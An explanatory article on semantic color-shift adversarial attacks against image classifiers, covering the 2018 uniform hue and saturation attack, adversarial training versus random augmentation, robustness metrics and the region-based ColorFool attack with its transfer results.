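# Uniform Hue and Saturation Shifts as Adversarial Attacks, and Training Against Them

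## Hue, saturation and adversarial training explained

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "frog" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make the classifier get it wrong. Most research deals with alterations too small for a person to notice. A uniform hue and saturation shift turns every color in the picture by the same angle around the color wheel and makes all the colors stronger or weaker together. Anyone can see the change, since a red truck may come out green, but the picture still shows a truck. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) introduced the attack, which cut a standard network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. An obvious remedy is to train the network on shifted pictures, but it is less clear whether this makes the network harder to fool in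 general or only teaches it to ignore these particular shifts.

### Hue, saturation and value

A digital picture stores each pixel as three numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue (RGB), which here run from 0 to 1. HSV describes the same color with three different numbers. Hue is the position on the color wheel, an angle with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Saturation is colorfulness, from 0 for gray to 1 for the strongest color. Value is simply the largest of the red, green and blue components. OpenCV's *Color conversions*, a documentation page of an open-source computer vision library, gives the formulas. Write m for the smallest of the three components:

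V = max(R, G, B)

S = (V − m) / V, or 0 when V = 0

H = 60 · (G − B) / (V − m) when red is the largest component

H = 120 + 60 · (B − R) / (V − m) when green is the largest

H = 240 + 60 · (R − G) / (V − m) when blue is the largest

If the hue comes out negative, one adds 360.

A pixel with RGB (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) is a brownish orange. Its largest component is red, so V = 0.8. Its smallest is 0.2, so S = (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75. Its hue is 60 · (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 20°, a third of the way from red (0°) to yellow (60°).

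Hosseini and Poovendran rescale hue so that a full turn equals 1, and then shift the whole picture with two numbers, δH and δS:

H* = (H + δH) mod 1

S* = S + δS, cut off at 0 and 1

V* = V

Hue wraps around because the color wheel is a circle, while saturation stops at its minimum and maximum. With δH = 1/3 and δS = 0, the example pixel's hue moves from 20° to 140° and the pixel becomes (0.2, 0.8, 0.4), a strong green with the same three channel values in a different order. With δH = 0 and δS = −0.75, it becomes (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), a light gray.

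Some attacks work in Lab instead, a color space with one lightness channel (L, from 0 to 100) and two color channels (a, from green to red, and b, from blue to yellow). Lab was designed so that colors an equal distance apart look roughly equally different, though it achieves this imperfectly, especially among the blues. HSV was not designed for this. For example, by OpenCV's formulas, the shift from orange to green above raises L from about 74 to 84 but leaves value unchanged.

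### What the attacker may do and know

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a description of the attacks it covers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, call this description the threat model and include in it the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For images, the most important part is the set of changes the attacker may make. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a truck with one of a frog, and "frog" would then be the correct answer.

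The most familiar limit is the ℓ∞ bound, under which no pixel value may change by more than a small amount ε. A common choice is ε = 8 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1. Attacks under limits of this kind are called pixel-norm attacks. Most uniform color shifts far exceed such a bound. For the orange pixel above, a hue turn of just over 3° reaches the limit, and the turn to green changes the red component by 0.6, about nineteen times the limit. But color shifts allow far fewer kinds of change, because they have only two adjustable numbers for the whole picture, while a pixel-norm attack on a picture of just 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072.

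Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the full model, including its internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send it images and see its outputs. Usage varies, however. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) calls attacks that query the model "gray-box" and reserves "black-box" for attackers who must make their images on another model and hope that they also fool the target, an effect called transfer. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box testing is the most common in the field because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defense.

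The standard white-box search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. From the model's parameters one can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for every pixel value whether raising it or lowering it would make the loss grow. PGD moves each value one step in the harmful direction, pulls back any value that has left the permitted range, and repeats:

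x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ]

Here x(t) is the picture after t steps, α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient at x(t), and Π is the pulling back, or projection. (The name is slightly misleading, since the search climbs the loss; it descends only on the negative of it.)

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, apply the same method to color. They compute the gradient with respect to the hue shift or the saturation change, update that one number, and clip it to its permitted interval. They multiply saturation by a factor, whereas Hosseini and Poovendran add a number to it. A gray pixel has saturation 0, so multiplication leaves it gray while addition tints it. "Saturation attacks" in two papers may therefore produce different sets of images.

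### Training on the worst case and training at random

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

minimize over θ: E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for a picture, y for its correct class, Δ for the set of permitted changes, and E for the average over pictures. The inner maximum is the attack, which seeks the permitted change that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it fits the network to the attacked pictures. Each training step attacks the current batch with PGD and then adjusts the parameters on the result. Color training changes the formula only by replacing x + δ with the picture after a shift of hue and saturation.

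Their experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 inside a bound of 8. (Seven steps of 2 could add up to 14, so the projection is needed to keep the changes within the bound.) The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step white-box attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. Seven-step attack pictures made on an independently trained copy lowered it only to 64.2%. The same network was attacked each time and only the search differed, so measured robustness is an upper limit that a better search can lower.

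Random augmentation is an alternative that takes less computation, because it trains on randomly shifted pictures instead of searching for the most damaging shift. In the formula, an average over shifts replaces the inner maximum. Hosseini and Poovendran trained a network this way on the original pictures together with copies whose hue they shifted anywhere on the wheel and whose saturation they shifted by anything from −1 to 1. Its accuracy under their attack was 69.1%, a large gain over 5.7%, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 89.9%.

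The maximum loss can still be much higher than the average. Suppose the network classifies a picture correctly under 99% of all shifts. Training on random shifts will seldom include the bad 1%, and the average loss will look fine. But an attacker who tries 1,000 random shifts has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing all the bad ones. Carlini and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a system fails one time in a billion and a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

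Searching for the worst shift, rather than drawing shifts at random, probably helps less for color than for pixel-norm attacks. A color shift has only two parameters, so a few thousand random draws cover the possibilities fairly densely, which they could not do for 3,072 pixel values. How much the search helps for color has to be measured, so a study that credits adversarial color training with a benefit should compare it with random color augmentation as well as ordinary training.

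### Two ways to keep score

Robust accuracy is the share of all test pictures that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Success rate is the share of pictures on which the attack produces a wrong answer. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original picture must have been classified correctly in the first place. Hsiung and colleagues require it, and on that definition, provided the attacker may also leave a picture alone,

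success rate = 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy

where clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered pictures.

The two measures can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose we test both models on 1,000 pictures. Model A classifies 950 correctly before the attack and 570 under it, while Model B classifies 700 correctly before the attack and 525 under it.

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Success rate of the attack |
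|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 57% | 40% |
| Model B | 70% | 52.5% | 25% |

Model A has higher robust accuracy, but model B has a much lower attack success rate. If we instead count every picture, and treat the ones a model already got wrong as successes for the attacker, the success rates become 43% for A and 47.5% for B, so A is better on both measures.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate also disagree in real results. Hsiung and colleagues ran a hue attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 76.1% and a robust accuracy of 50.9%. The network from their generalized adversarial training (GAT), which trains on color and several other changes together, had 60.0% and 51.0%. The robust accuracies are almost equal, but the formula above gives success rates of about 33% and 15%, so the attack looks less than half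 as effective against GAT.

Robust accuracy is usually more informative for someone using the classifier, because it counts every mistake, whatever the cause. Success rate measures only the damage the attack does, which can make a poor model look robust, so it is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy. A CIFAR-10 classifier that labels every image "cat" has a success rate of zero, since no attack can change its prediction, but its clean accuracy is only 10%. Some of the small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD did end up predicting a single class for every image.

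### What color training might improve

The claim that a network is "more robust" after training on the worst hue and saturation shifts could mean four things.

Successful adversarial training could mean, at a minimum, that the network resists the same shifts on pictures it has not seen. But a network can adapt to the particular method used to search for harmful shifts during training, and Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with that same method is likely to overstate robustness.

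A network that resists uniform hue and saturation shifts may also resist other color changes, such as a change of brightness or a new color for one object but not the background. If the network has stopped using color altogether, any recoloring that leaves light and dark alone should be harmless. But it may have learned to ignore only absolute hue and still use the differences between hues. A uniform shift preserves those differences because it turns all hues by the same angle, so two regions 90° apart on the color wheel remain 90° apart. Such a network could fail when only one region is recolored.

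Training against hue and saturation shifts might also help a network cope with other natural changes, such as blur, fog, snow or photographs from a new source. The argument is that a network that can't rely on color has to rely more on shape, which survives many of these changes. Hosseini and Poovendran, whose work started from the human tendency to name objects by shape, warned that the gain from training their network on random color shifts may not show that it had learned higher-level features. They thought it would probably remain vulnerable to other changes that preserve the object.

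Finally, it could mean that the network resists pixel-norm attacks. The two sets of permitted changes barely overlap, because all but very slight color shifts exceed the ℓ∞ bound, and the fine noise of a pixel-norm attack is not a uniform color shift. If training on one protects against the other, that protection must come from what the network learned, since the definitions do not guarantee it.

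Carry-over is robustness to one kind of change that comes from training on another. Here, it means gains against changes other than the color shifts used in training, and it counts only if those other changes were absent from training. GAT, for instance, includes ℓ∞ changes among its training attacks, so its resistance to ℓ∞ attacks cannot by itself count as a benefit of color training. The central question is which of these gains worst-case color training produces, how large each one is, and how much of it random color augmentation would have produced anyway.

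## The 2018 attack that shifts the hue and saturation of a whole image

By 2018, several defenses against adversarial examples worked by filtering small perturbations out of a picture or by training the network on them. Hosseini and Poovendran wanted an attack that such defenses would miss, so they chose a large, smooth change in color that leaves the object clearly recognizable to people. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing attack images on human viewers, describes theirs as the first color-based "unrestricted" attack, meaning one without a small numerical bound on the pixel changes.

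### The shape-bias premise

The attack changes color because people have a shape bias, a tendency to go by shape when they decide what to call a new thing. The classic evidence is a 1988 experiment by the psychologists Landau, Smith and Jones, described in Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*. A researcher showed a three-year-old a small, blue, U-shaped wooden toy and called it a "dax", a word the child had never heard. The researcher then showed the child seven more toys. Some had the same shape but a different size, some were made of cloth or sponge, and some matched the dax in size and texture but not in shape. According to a grant abstract on Grantome, two- and three-year-olds and adults all extended the new name to objects of the same shape, whatever their texture or size.

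Neither description of what varied mentions color. Hosseini and Poovendran first write that shape outweighs "size or texture", and a page later that people prefer shape to color. Extending the claim to color is defensible, because later versions of the experiment did set color matches against shape matches, and young children still chose by shape. A bigger problem is that naming a new object is different from recognizing a familiar one. A child who calls every U-shaped toy a dax may still use color to tell a lemon from a lime.

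Recognition experiments support the premise more directly. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), removing all color from the pictures lowered human accuracy by 1.88%, which was not statistically significant, and the accuracy of three networks by 4.81%. *Seeing eye-to-eye* (2020) tested a harsher change, a primary color laid over the whole picture. The accuracy of 63 people fell by 8.09% and that of three networks by 39.68%. The drop for the networks was not significant, but a significant result was very unlikely with only three networks. So people cope well with altered color, though not perfectly.

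Hosseini and Poovendran also expected a good classifier to share the bias. They cited *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) as evidence that networks trained on ImageNet do. That experiment gave the Inception network a picture of an object and two others, one with the same shape in a different color and one with the same color in a different shape, and recorded which of the two the network treated as more similar to the first. The network chose the shape match 68% of the time on 50 sets of laboratory pictures and 97% on 30 sets from the web. The preference varied greatly between copies of the network that differed only in their random starting values. The experiment did not involve VGG16, the 16-layer network that Hosseini and Poovendran attacked, or the small CIFAR-10 pictures they used.

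A preference for shape would not have protected the network anyway. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) distinguish the cue a model prefers when two cues conflict from the cues it relies on in ordinary pictures. A model can classify by shape whenever shape and color conflict and still lose accuracy when the color changes. They also found that models trained on medical images rely on color more than models trained on everyday photographs do. If the color of a tissue sample is part of the diagnosis, the original label may no longer be correct after recoloring, in which case it is not an error for the classifier to change its answer.

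### From human vision to two numbers

Hosseini and Poovendran state the attacker's task in general terms first. Write F for the classifier, x for the original picture and Ω for the human visual system:

find x* such that Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x)

The person must see the same object, and the classifier must change its answer. Nobody can compute Ω, so they replace the first condition with one that a program can check. They treat the value channel as the carrier of the object's structure and require that it stay the same:

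find x* such that V* = V and F(x*) ≠ F(x)

This condition is much weaker than the one it replaces, because a pixel's value is only the largest of its red, green and blue components. White and pure red both have value 1, so an attacker could paint a red truck across a white sky without changing any pixel's value. Hosseini and Poovendran raise a milder problem: independent random changes to each pixel leave visible noise. They address both problems by giving every pixel the same hue shift δH and the same saturation shift δS, which leaves no freedom to draw anything new.

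They add a preference among the shifts that work. A large negative δS turns the picture gray and a large positive one makes it garish, so the final problem is:

minimize |δS| over all uniform color shifts for which F(x*) ≠ F(x)

The quantity that the attack minimizes does not include hue, so a half turn of the color wheel, which makes a red truck cyan, counts as no worse than a turn of one degree. The attack therefore penalizes an unnatural amount of color, but not a color that is unnatural for a particular object.

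The brownish orange pixel from the background, RGB (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), shows what a combined shift does. Its hue is 20°, its saturation 0.75 and its value 0.8. Take δH = +0.5, which is half a turn, and δS = −0.25. The hue becomes 200°, the saturation 0.5, and the value stays at 0.8. The smallest component must then be 0.8 · (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A hue of 200° lies between cyan (180°) and blue (240°), so blue is the largest component and red the smallest. Green follows from the hue formula:

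240 + 60 · (0.4 − G) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 200, so G ≈ 0.67

The new pixel is about (0.40, 0.67, 0.80), a soft blue.

### The random search

To solve the problem Hosseini and Poovendran use a random search with at most N = 1,000 trials. Trial number i, counting from 0, goes as follows:

1. Draw δH uniformly from 0 to 1, so that every turn of the wheel is equally likely.
2. Draw δS uniformly from −i/N to i/N.
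3. Shift the original picture by these two numbers and run the classifier on it.
4. If the answer differs from the answer on the original, return the shifted picture and stop. Otherwise go on to the next trial.

The saturation interval has no width in trial 0, so the first attempt changes only hue. The saturation shift can reach 0.1 in either direction by trial 100 and almost 1 by the last trial. The attack is black-box because the attacker needs only the network's predictions, and it uses up to 1,000 queries per picture.

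The widening interval only approximates the minimization, because the search returns the first shift that works, and a later draw might have worked with a smaller change in saturation. The search also tries small saturation shifts much more often than large ones. On average, about 330 of the 1,000 draws have a saturation shift of at most 0.1 in size, about 150 exceed 0.5, and only about five exceed 0.9. If the network misclassifies an image only after a drastic change in saturation, the search could easily fail to find a shift that works.

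### What happened on CIFAR-10

The attack cut the accuracy of a pretrained VGG16 network from 93.6% to 5.7%, which means the network misclassified about 94% of the pictures it had previously classified correctly. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks did hardly better, at 8.4%. The sample pictures in the published paper include an airplane classified as a dog, an automobile as a frog, and a bird as a ship. Hosseini and Poovendran don't break down the errors by class or hue, so it is unclear whether color explains these mistakes, for example because frogs are often green and ships often appear against blue.

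They also tried a targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong class. It succeeded in 35.4% of cases on pictures that the network had classified correctly. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for every picture, so an average picture could be turned into 0.354 · 9, or about 3.2, of them. That is a lot for a search over two numbers. The network's answer passes through several classes as the hue changes.

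Hosseini and Poovendran judged by eye that the object remains recognizable in all the adversarial pictures. They did not run a test with human viewers, but *SCOOTER* later did.

### One try against a thousand

The first trial, which shifted hue by a random amount and left saturation unchanged, fooled VGG16 on more than 14% of the pictures. A test with only one random recoloring per picture would have made the network seem fairly robust, but 1,000 tries per picture fooled it on almost all of them.

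The two results fit together because the attacker needs only one success per picture. Suppose that a share p of all shifts fools the network on a given picture, and that the attacker draws n shifts independently. The chance that at least one of them works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of shifts that fool the network | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
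| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The actual search draws from a widening interval, so its odds change from trial to trial, but the logic is the same.

The 14% error on one try is an average over pictures, so it is a poor guide to the error after many tries. If every picture were vulnerable to 14% of the shifts, 20 tries would defeat 95% of the pictures. If instead 14% of the pictures failed under every shift and the rest under none, 1,000 tries would defeat no more than the first did. VGG16's 5.7% is close to the first case, which means that nearly every picture is misclassified under some shifts, even if most shifts do no harm.

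This also explains why other experiments found networks rather tolerant of color changes. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared how well people and three networks, including VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG16, sorted pictures into 16 everyday categories. The networks did about as well as the people on greyscale pictures and on pictures in opponent colors. Each of these is a single fixed change, made without regard to the network's weak points. A network can pass such a test and still fail when an attacker can choose the color, though the comparison is loose because the task was also different.

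### The first training result

The VGG16 that Hosseini and Poovendran trained with random augmentation classified 89.9% of unaltered pictures correctly and 69.1% under the attack. The attack made it misclassify about 23% of the pictures it had first classified correctly, compared with about 94% for the pretrained network.

This result is the main reason to doubt that color training needs a worst-case search, but it does not settle how well random training can work. Hosseini and Poovendran drew the saturation shifts for training uniformly from −1 to 1, so half of the shifted copies had a shift above 0.5 in size, compared with only about 15% of the attack's draws. Much of the training therefore used nearly gray or garish images that the attack seldom produces. Drawing the training shifts the way the attack does might have worked better, but they tried only one way of drawing them.

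The 3.7-point drop in accuracy on unaltered pictures is also hard to attribute. The 93.6% is a pretrained network's accuracy, and part of the gap could come from differences in training other than the color shifts. A VGG16 trained the same way on only unshifted pictures would have shown how much the augmentation lowered accuracy.

Some uniform color shifts may still fool the network on the 69.1% of pictures that survived all 1,000 draws. If each draw has a 0.3% chance of fooling it on a given picture, that picture has about a 5% chance of surviving all 1,000.

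Hosseini and Poovendran warned that the network would probably remain vulnerable to other changes. They based this on work by Jo and Bengio, who had lowered network accuracy by more than 20% in the worst case by filtering pictures so that the objects stayed recognizable but the fine statistics of the image changed. On this view, robustness from augmentation may reflect only familiarity with the augmentation.

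Geirhos and colleagues trained networks from scratch on distorted pictures, and the networks consistently beat people on the exact distortion they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance level on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, even though the two look much alike to people. Color shifts might be different from noise, because a network that learns to disregard hue might gain more general robustness. But Hosseini and Poovendran tested their augmented network only on uniform color shifts, so their experiment offers no evidence that it did.

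### Does value preserve the structure?

The value component of HSV is a poor measure of brightness, so a uniform shift in hue and saturation can change brightness as well as color. The discussion so far has assumed that it changes only color. Hosseini and Poovendran describe HSV as a space that separates color from "the object structure (brightness)", and *Structure-Preserving Transformation* (2018), another attack paper, follows the same reasoning and keeps the brightness component fixed to preserve shape.

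A better one is relative luminance, which weights the three components by how bright they look. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition*, a page from the organization that sets web standards, gives the formula for ordinary screen colors:

Y = 0.2126 · R′ + 0.7152 · G′ + 0.0722 · B′

Here R′, G′ and B′ are the components after conversion to amounts of light. For a component c above about 0.04, the conversion is ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4. The conversion leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. Black has a luminance of 0 and white has a luminance of 1.

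Pure yellow, (1, 1, 0), and pure blue, (0, 0, 1), both have value 1, but yellow's luminance is 0.2126 + 0.7152 = 0.93 and blue's is 0.07. They lie half a turn apart on the color wheel, so a hue shift of 0.5 turns a light yellow bird on a dark blue background into a dark blue bird on a light yellow background.

That resembles a photographic negative. Hosseini and Poovendran contrast negatives with their own images because people find negatives harder to recognize. The effect is smaller in most photographs because their colors are less saturated. At a saturation of 0.25 and a value of 1, for example, yellow has a luminance of 0.97 and blue has a luminance of 0.56.

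Saturation shifts change luminance more predictably than hue shifts do. Lowering saturation at a fixed value raises the two smaller components, so the pixel always gets lighter, and raising saturation always makes it darker. For the orange pixel above, the half turn of hue raises luminance from 0.23 to 0.28, and the drop in saturation then raises it to 0.36, more than 50% above where it started, while its value stays at 0.8. In the extreme case, pure blue loses all its saturation and becomes white, and its luminance rises from 0.07 to 1.

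An edge can also be absent from the value channel. White, pure yellow and pure blue all have value 1, so the yellow bird is invisible against its blue background in that channel. Removing all saturation turns both white, and the bird disappears from the image. This will not happen often, because real photographs have shading and muted colors and the search rarely draws so strong a shift. Still, keeping value fixed does not guarantee that an image keeps its structure, even when every pixel gets the same shift.

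The attack changes only color as HSV defines it, but a viewer also sees changes in lightness. The fall in accuracy to 5.7% therefore does not measure reliance on color alone, because some of the network's errors may come from the altered patterns of light and dark. Shifting the hue while holding luminance constant could separate the two causes, but it would restrict the available colors. For example, a blue as luminous as pure yellow would have to be almost white.

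The 2018 attack can also tint gray pixels. When red, green and blue are equal, the hue formula divides zero by zero, so a program has to fill in some number. *Effects of the retina-inspired light intensity encoding on color discrimination performance* (2026) gives the usual convention, which sets the hue of gray to 0, the position of red. This value has no effect while saturation is 0, but the attack adds to saturation. With δH = +0.5 and δS = +0.25, a light gray pixel (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) gets a hue of 180° and a saturation of 0.25, and becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0.8), a pale cyan. The cyan hue comes only from the convention and the hue shift.

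Nearly gray pixels behave worse. On a 0–255 scale, (128, 127, 127) and (127, 127, 128) look identical, but the formula treats the first as red and the second as blue. Adding 0.5 to the saturation without changing the hue turns them into (128, 63, 63) and (63, 63, 128), a dull red and a dull blue, so a difference of one step grows to 65. A gray road or cloudy sky with a little noise could therefore develop colored speckles, which Hosseini and Poovendran introduced the uniform shift to avoid.

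Hsiung and colleagues multiply saturation by a factor, which also prevents this, so a factor of 1.5 leaves the two near-gray pixels looking as they did. The gray-pixel problem is consistent with the claim that the attack changes only color, apart from slightly darkening the tinted pixels. But it shows that the attack does more than move every existing color by the same amount, because it also creates color where there was none.

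We don't know how much invented tints contribute to the 5.7%, because Hosseini and Poovendran do not report which saturation shifts succeeded. The first trial leaves saturation unchanged, so gray pixels stay gray. The 14% of pictures misclassified after a single hue shift therefore had no invented tints, although their luminance did change.

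## ColorFool and the recoloring of selected regions

The 2018 attack gives every pixel the same shift, so a face, a lawn and a wall all change together. People accept a wall in almost any color, but they notice green skin at once. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) therefore divides the picture into regions and limits the change in four kinds where people have firm expectations about color, namely people, vegetation, water and sky. Everything else may take any color. The attack also works in Lab and leaves the lightness channel alone, whereas the 2018 attack fixes only value and can make a region visibly lighter or darker.

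### How ColorFool recolors a picture

ColorFool first uses a segmentation network to assign every pixel to one of 150 types of region. The network learned these types from ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs with labeled regions. ColorFool then merges some of these types. For example, it counts trees and grass as vegetation, and seas, rivers, lakes and swimming pools as water.

ColorFool then converts the picture to Lab and runs a series of trials. In trial n of at most N, it changes each region as follows:

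L* = L

a* = a + (n/N) · Na

b* = b + (n/N) · Nb

Na and Nb are random numbers whose range depends on the region.

| Region | Range of the random numbers | Where the colors end up at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Both are 0 | Unchanged |
| Vegetation | Keeps a at or below 0 and b at or above 0 | Between green and yellow |
| Water and sky | Keeps both a and b at or below 0 | Between green and blue |
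| Everything else | Any value from −127 to 128 | Anywhere |

ColorFool converts the result back to RGB and runs the classifier on it. If the prediction has changed, the attack stops. Otherwise, it goes back to the original picture and draws new numbers for the next trial. Like the 2018 attack, it needs only the classifier's predictions.

The factor n/N keeps the early changes small. A tenth of the way through the trials, the a and b values of a free region can each change by at most about 13. The 2018 attack widens only its saturation range this way, and can shift the hue by any amount in the first trial.

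In ColorFool's formula, all the free regions share one pair of random numbers, so a wall, a car and a dog in the same picture get the same shift. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020), a later paper on adversarial image filters, gives the formula with a separate pair for each region. If the original formula is right, a picture with vegetation, water, sky and other things has eight adjustable numbers, while a photograph of a teapot on a kitchen table has only two, and the attack becomes a uniform shift of the whole picture.

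But even when ColorFool treats the whole picture as one region, its shift differs from the 2018 attack's. The 2018 attack shifts the hue in HSV, which rotates all hues by the same angle and so preserves the differences between them. Adding to a and b, as ColorFool does, moves all colors in one direction and changes those differences. For example, a red at a = 40, b = 0 and a green at a = −40, b = 0 have hues 180° apart. Adding 60 to b in both turns the red orange and the green yellowish, and leaves them only 67° apart. It also turns any gray in the picture yellow.

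### The sky rule

Suppose that the sky in a photograph has a from −10 to 0 and b from −40 to −10, a range of ordinary blues. For each channel, the rule takes the lowest and highest values in the region. The shift may run from −128 minus the lowest value up to 0 minus the highest:

Na: from −128 − (−10) = −118 to 0 − 0 = 0

Nb: from −128 − (−40) = −88 to 0 − (−10) = 10

For the sky, a and b can both fall as low as −128, the bottom of the scale, and rise as high as 0. So the sky always stays in the quarter of the color plane where a and b are negative or zero. Both ranges include 0, so the smaller shifts of the early trials stay in that quarter too.

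This is a broad definition of natural sky color. It allows a shift of −80 in a with b unchanged, which turns a blue sky strong turquoise.

The rule also assumes that the sky was originally blue. For a reddish-orange sunset with *a* from 10 to 30 and *b* from 20 to 50, the permitted shifts are −138 to −30 for *a* and −148 to −50 for *b*, and neither range includes 0. In early trials the sunset only fades a little, because the attack applies a small fraction of the shift, but at full strength it has to turn blue or green. Similarly, the vegetation rule would push red autumn leaves toward green or yellow, because the rules steer each region toward the usual color of its type.

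A few stray pixels can greatly change the allowed color shift, because its limits depend on the most extreme values in the region. Suppose the segmentation network labels part of a red kite, with a = 60, as sky. The allowed shift in a then shrinks from between −118 and 0 to between −118 and −60, so at full strength the whole sky must move at least 60 toward green.

Even with L fixed, strong shifts can darken a region, because many combinations of L, a and b do not exist as screen colors and ColorFool has to bring them back into the range of pixel values. For example, if a light gray wall has L = 80 and ColorFool adds 100 to a, the standard conversion formulas give a color that needs more than twice as much red light as a screen pixel can produce. If the program cuts the red off at its maximum, L drops to about 63. ColorFool still controls lightness better than the 2018 attack does.

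### Success on the attacked model

ColorFool changed the prediction of the 50-layer network ResNet50 on 97.5% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and 91.7% of 3,000 ImageNet pictures. Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested a version without the region rules, so it could recolor people and skies as freely as any other region. That version changed the prediction on 95.6% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 94.8% of the ImageNet pictures.

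So the rules do not change the attack's strength much. On ImageNet they weakened it by about three points, as expected, since they leave fewer colors to choose from. On CIFAR-10 they strengthened it by about two points, which is odd and, with 10,000 pictures, unlikely to be chance. The rules may have helped there by letting different parts of a picture shift in different directions, which a single shift can't do. Or the segmentation network, which was trained on scene photographs, may often mislabel pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so that the rules did something other than intended.

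These success rates count every change in the network's answer, including changes to answers that were already wrong. The filter paper by Shamsabadi and colleagues reports that accuracy on the same ImageNet pictures fell from 72.6% to 16.0%, but only 8.3% of the pictures kept their original answer. At least 7.7% of the pictures must therefore have gone from a wrong answer to the right one, and each of these counted as a success for the attacker. An attacker who left the misclassified pictures alone would have lowered accuracy to 8.3% or less.

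Most of the errors were also mild. The correct class was among the network's five most likely answers for 90.6% of the original pictures and 87.2% of the recolored ones. Shamsabadi and colleagues sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 11 broad groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and found that recoloring moved the network's answer to a different group for only 40.0% of the pictures. Of 390 recolored dog pictures, the network labeled 317 as another breed. Some breeds differ mainly in coat color, so the new answer may be reasonable for the recolored dog.

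The errors are mild partly because ColorFool stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, and the first class to overtake the correct one is usually a close competitor. The filter paper's attack, FilterFool, imitates ordinary photo adjustments such as sharpening and lowers the scores of all the classes in the original group together. It changed the predicted group for at least 99.9% of the pictures. The same objective could in principle guide a recoloring attack.

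Because the search is random, Shamsabadi and colleagues repeated it 500 times on each of 13 ImageNet pictures. For each picture, most runs ended in the same wrong class. The pictures on which the attack always succeeded usually needed few trials. These results suggest that each picture has a few nearby classes that many recolorings can reach.

### Transfer to other models

ColorFool is much weaker when its images have to transfer to another model, and weaker than the 2018 attack. The table gives success rates on ImageNet. AlexNet, a network from 2012, was the least accurate of the three models.

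| Images made on → tested on | 2018 attack | ColorFool | ColorFool without region rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 → ResNet18 | 54.0% | 34.8% | 36.2% |
| ResNet50 → AlexNet | 76.9% | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| ResNet18 → ResNet50 | 42.2% | 22.3% | 23.5% |
| ResNet18 → AlexNet | 75.7% | 54.3% | 58.0% |
| AlexNet → ResNet50 | 35.9% | 11.4% | 10.4% |
| AlexNet → ResNet18 | 43.1% | 14.7% | 13.7% |
| Average | 54.6% | 32.8% | 33.8% |

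The experiments covered three networks and three image datasets, one of which showed scenes that people might want to keep private, such as bedrooms. The 2018 attack transferred better than ColorFool in 17 of the 18 combinations of source network, target network and dataset. The exception was the transfer from ResNet18 to ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, where ColorFool reached 41.5% and the 2018 attack 33.9%.

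Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute the gap to the 2018 attack's large color changes across the whole picture, including regions that are informative to the classifier. The size of the changes probably matters more than their location, because removing ColorFool's region rules, which spare people and restrain skies, hardly improves transfer. With or without those rules, ColorFool tries small changes first and stops as soon as the attacked model misclassifies the image, so the result may only just fool that model and fail to fool another. The 2018 attack can rotate all the hues by half a circle in its first trial, and such a large change is more likely to fool several models at once.

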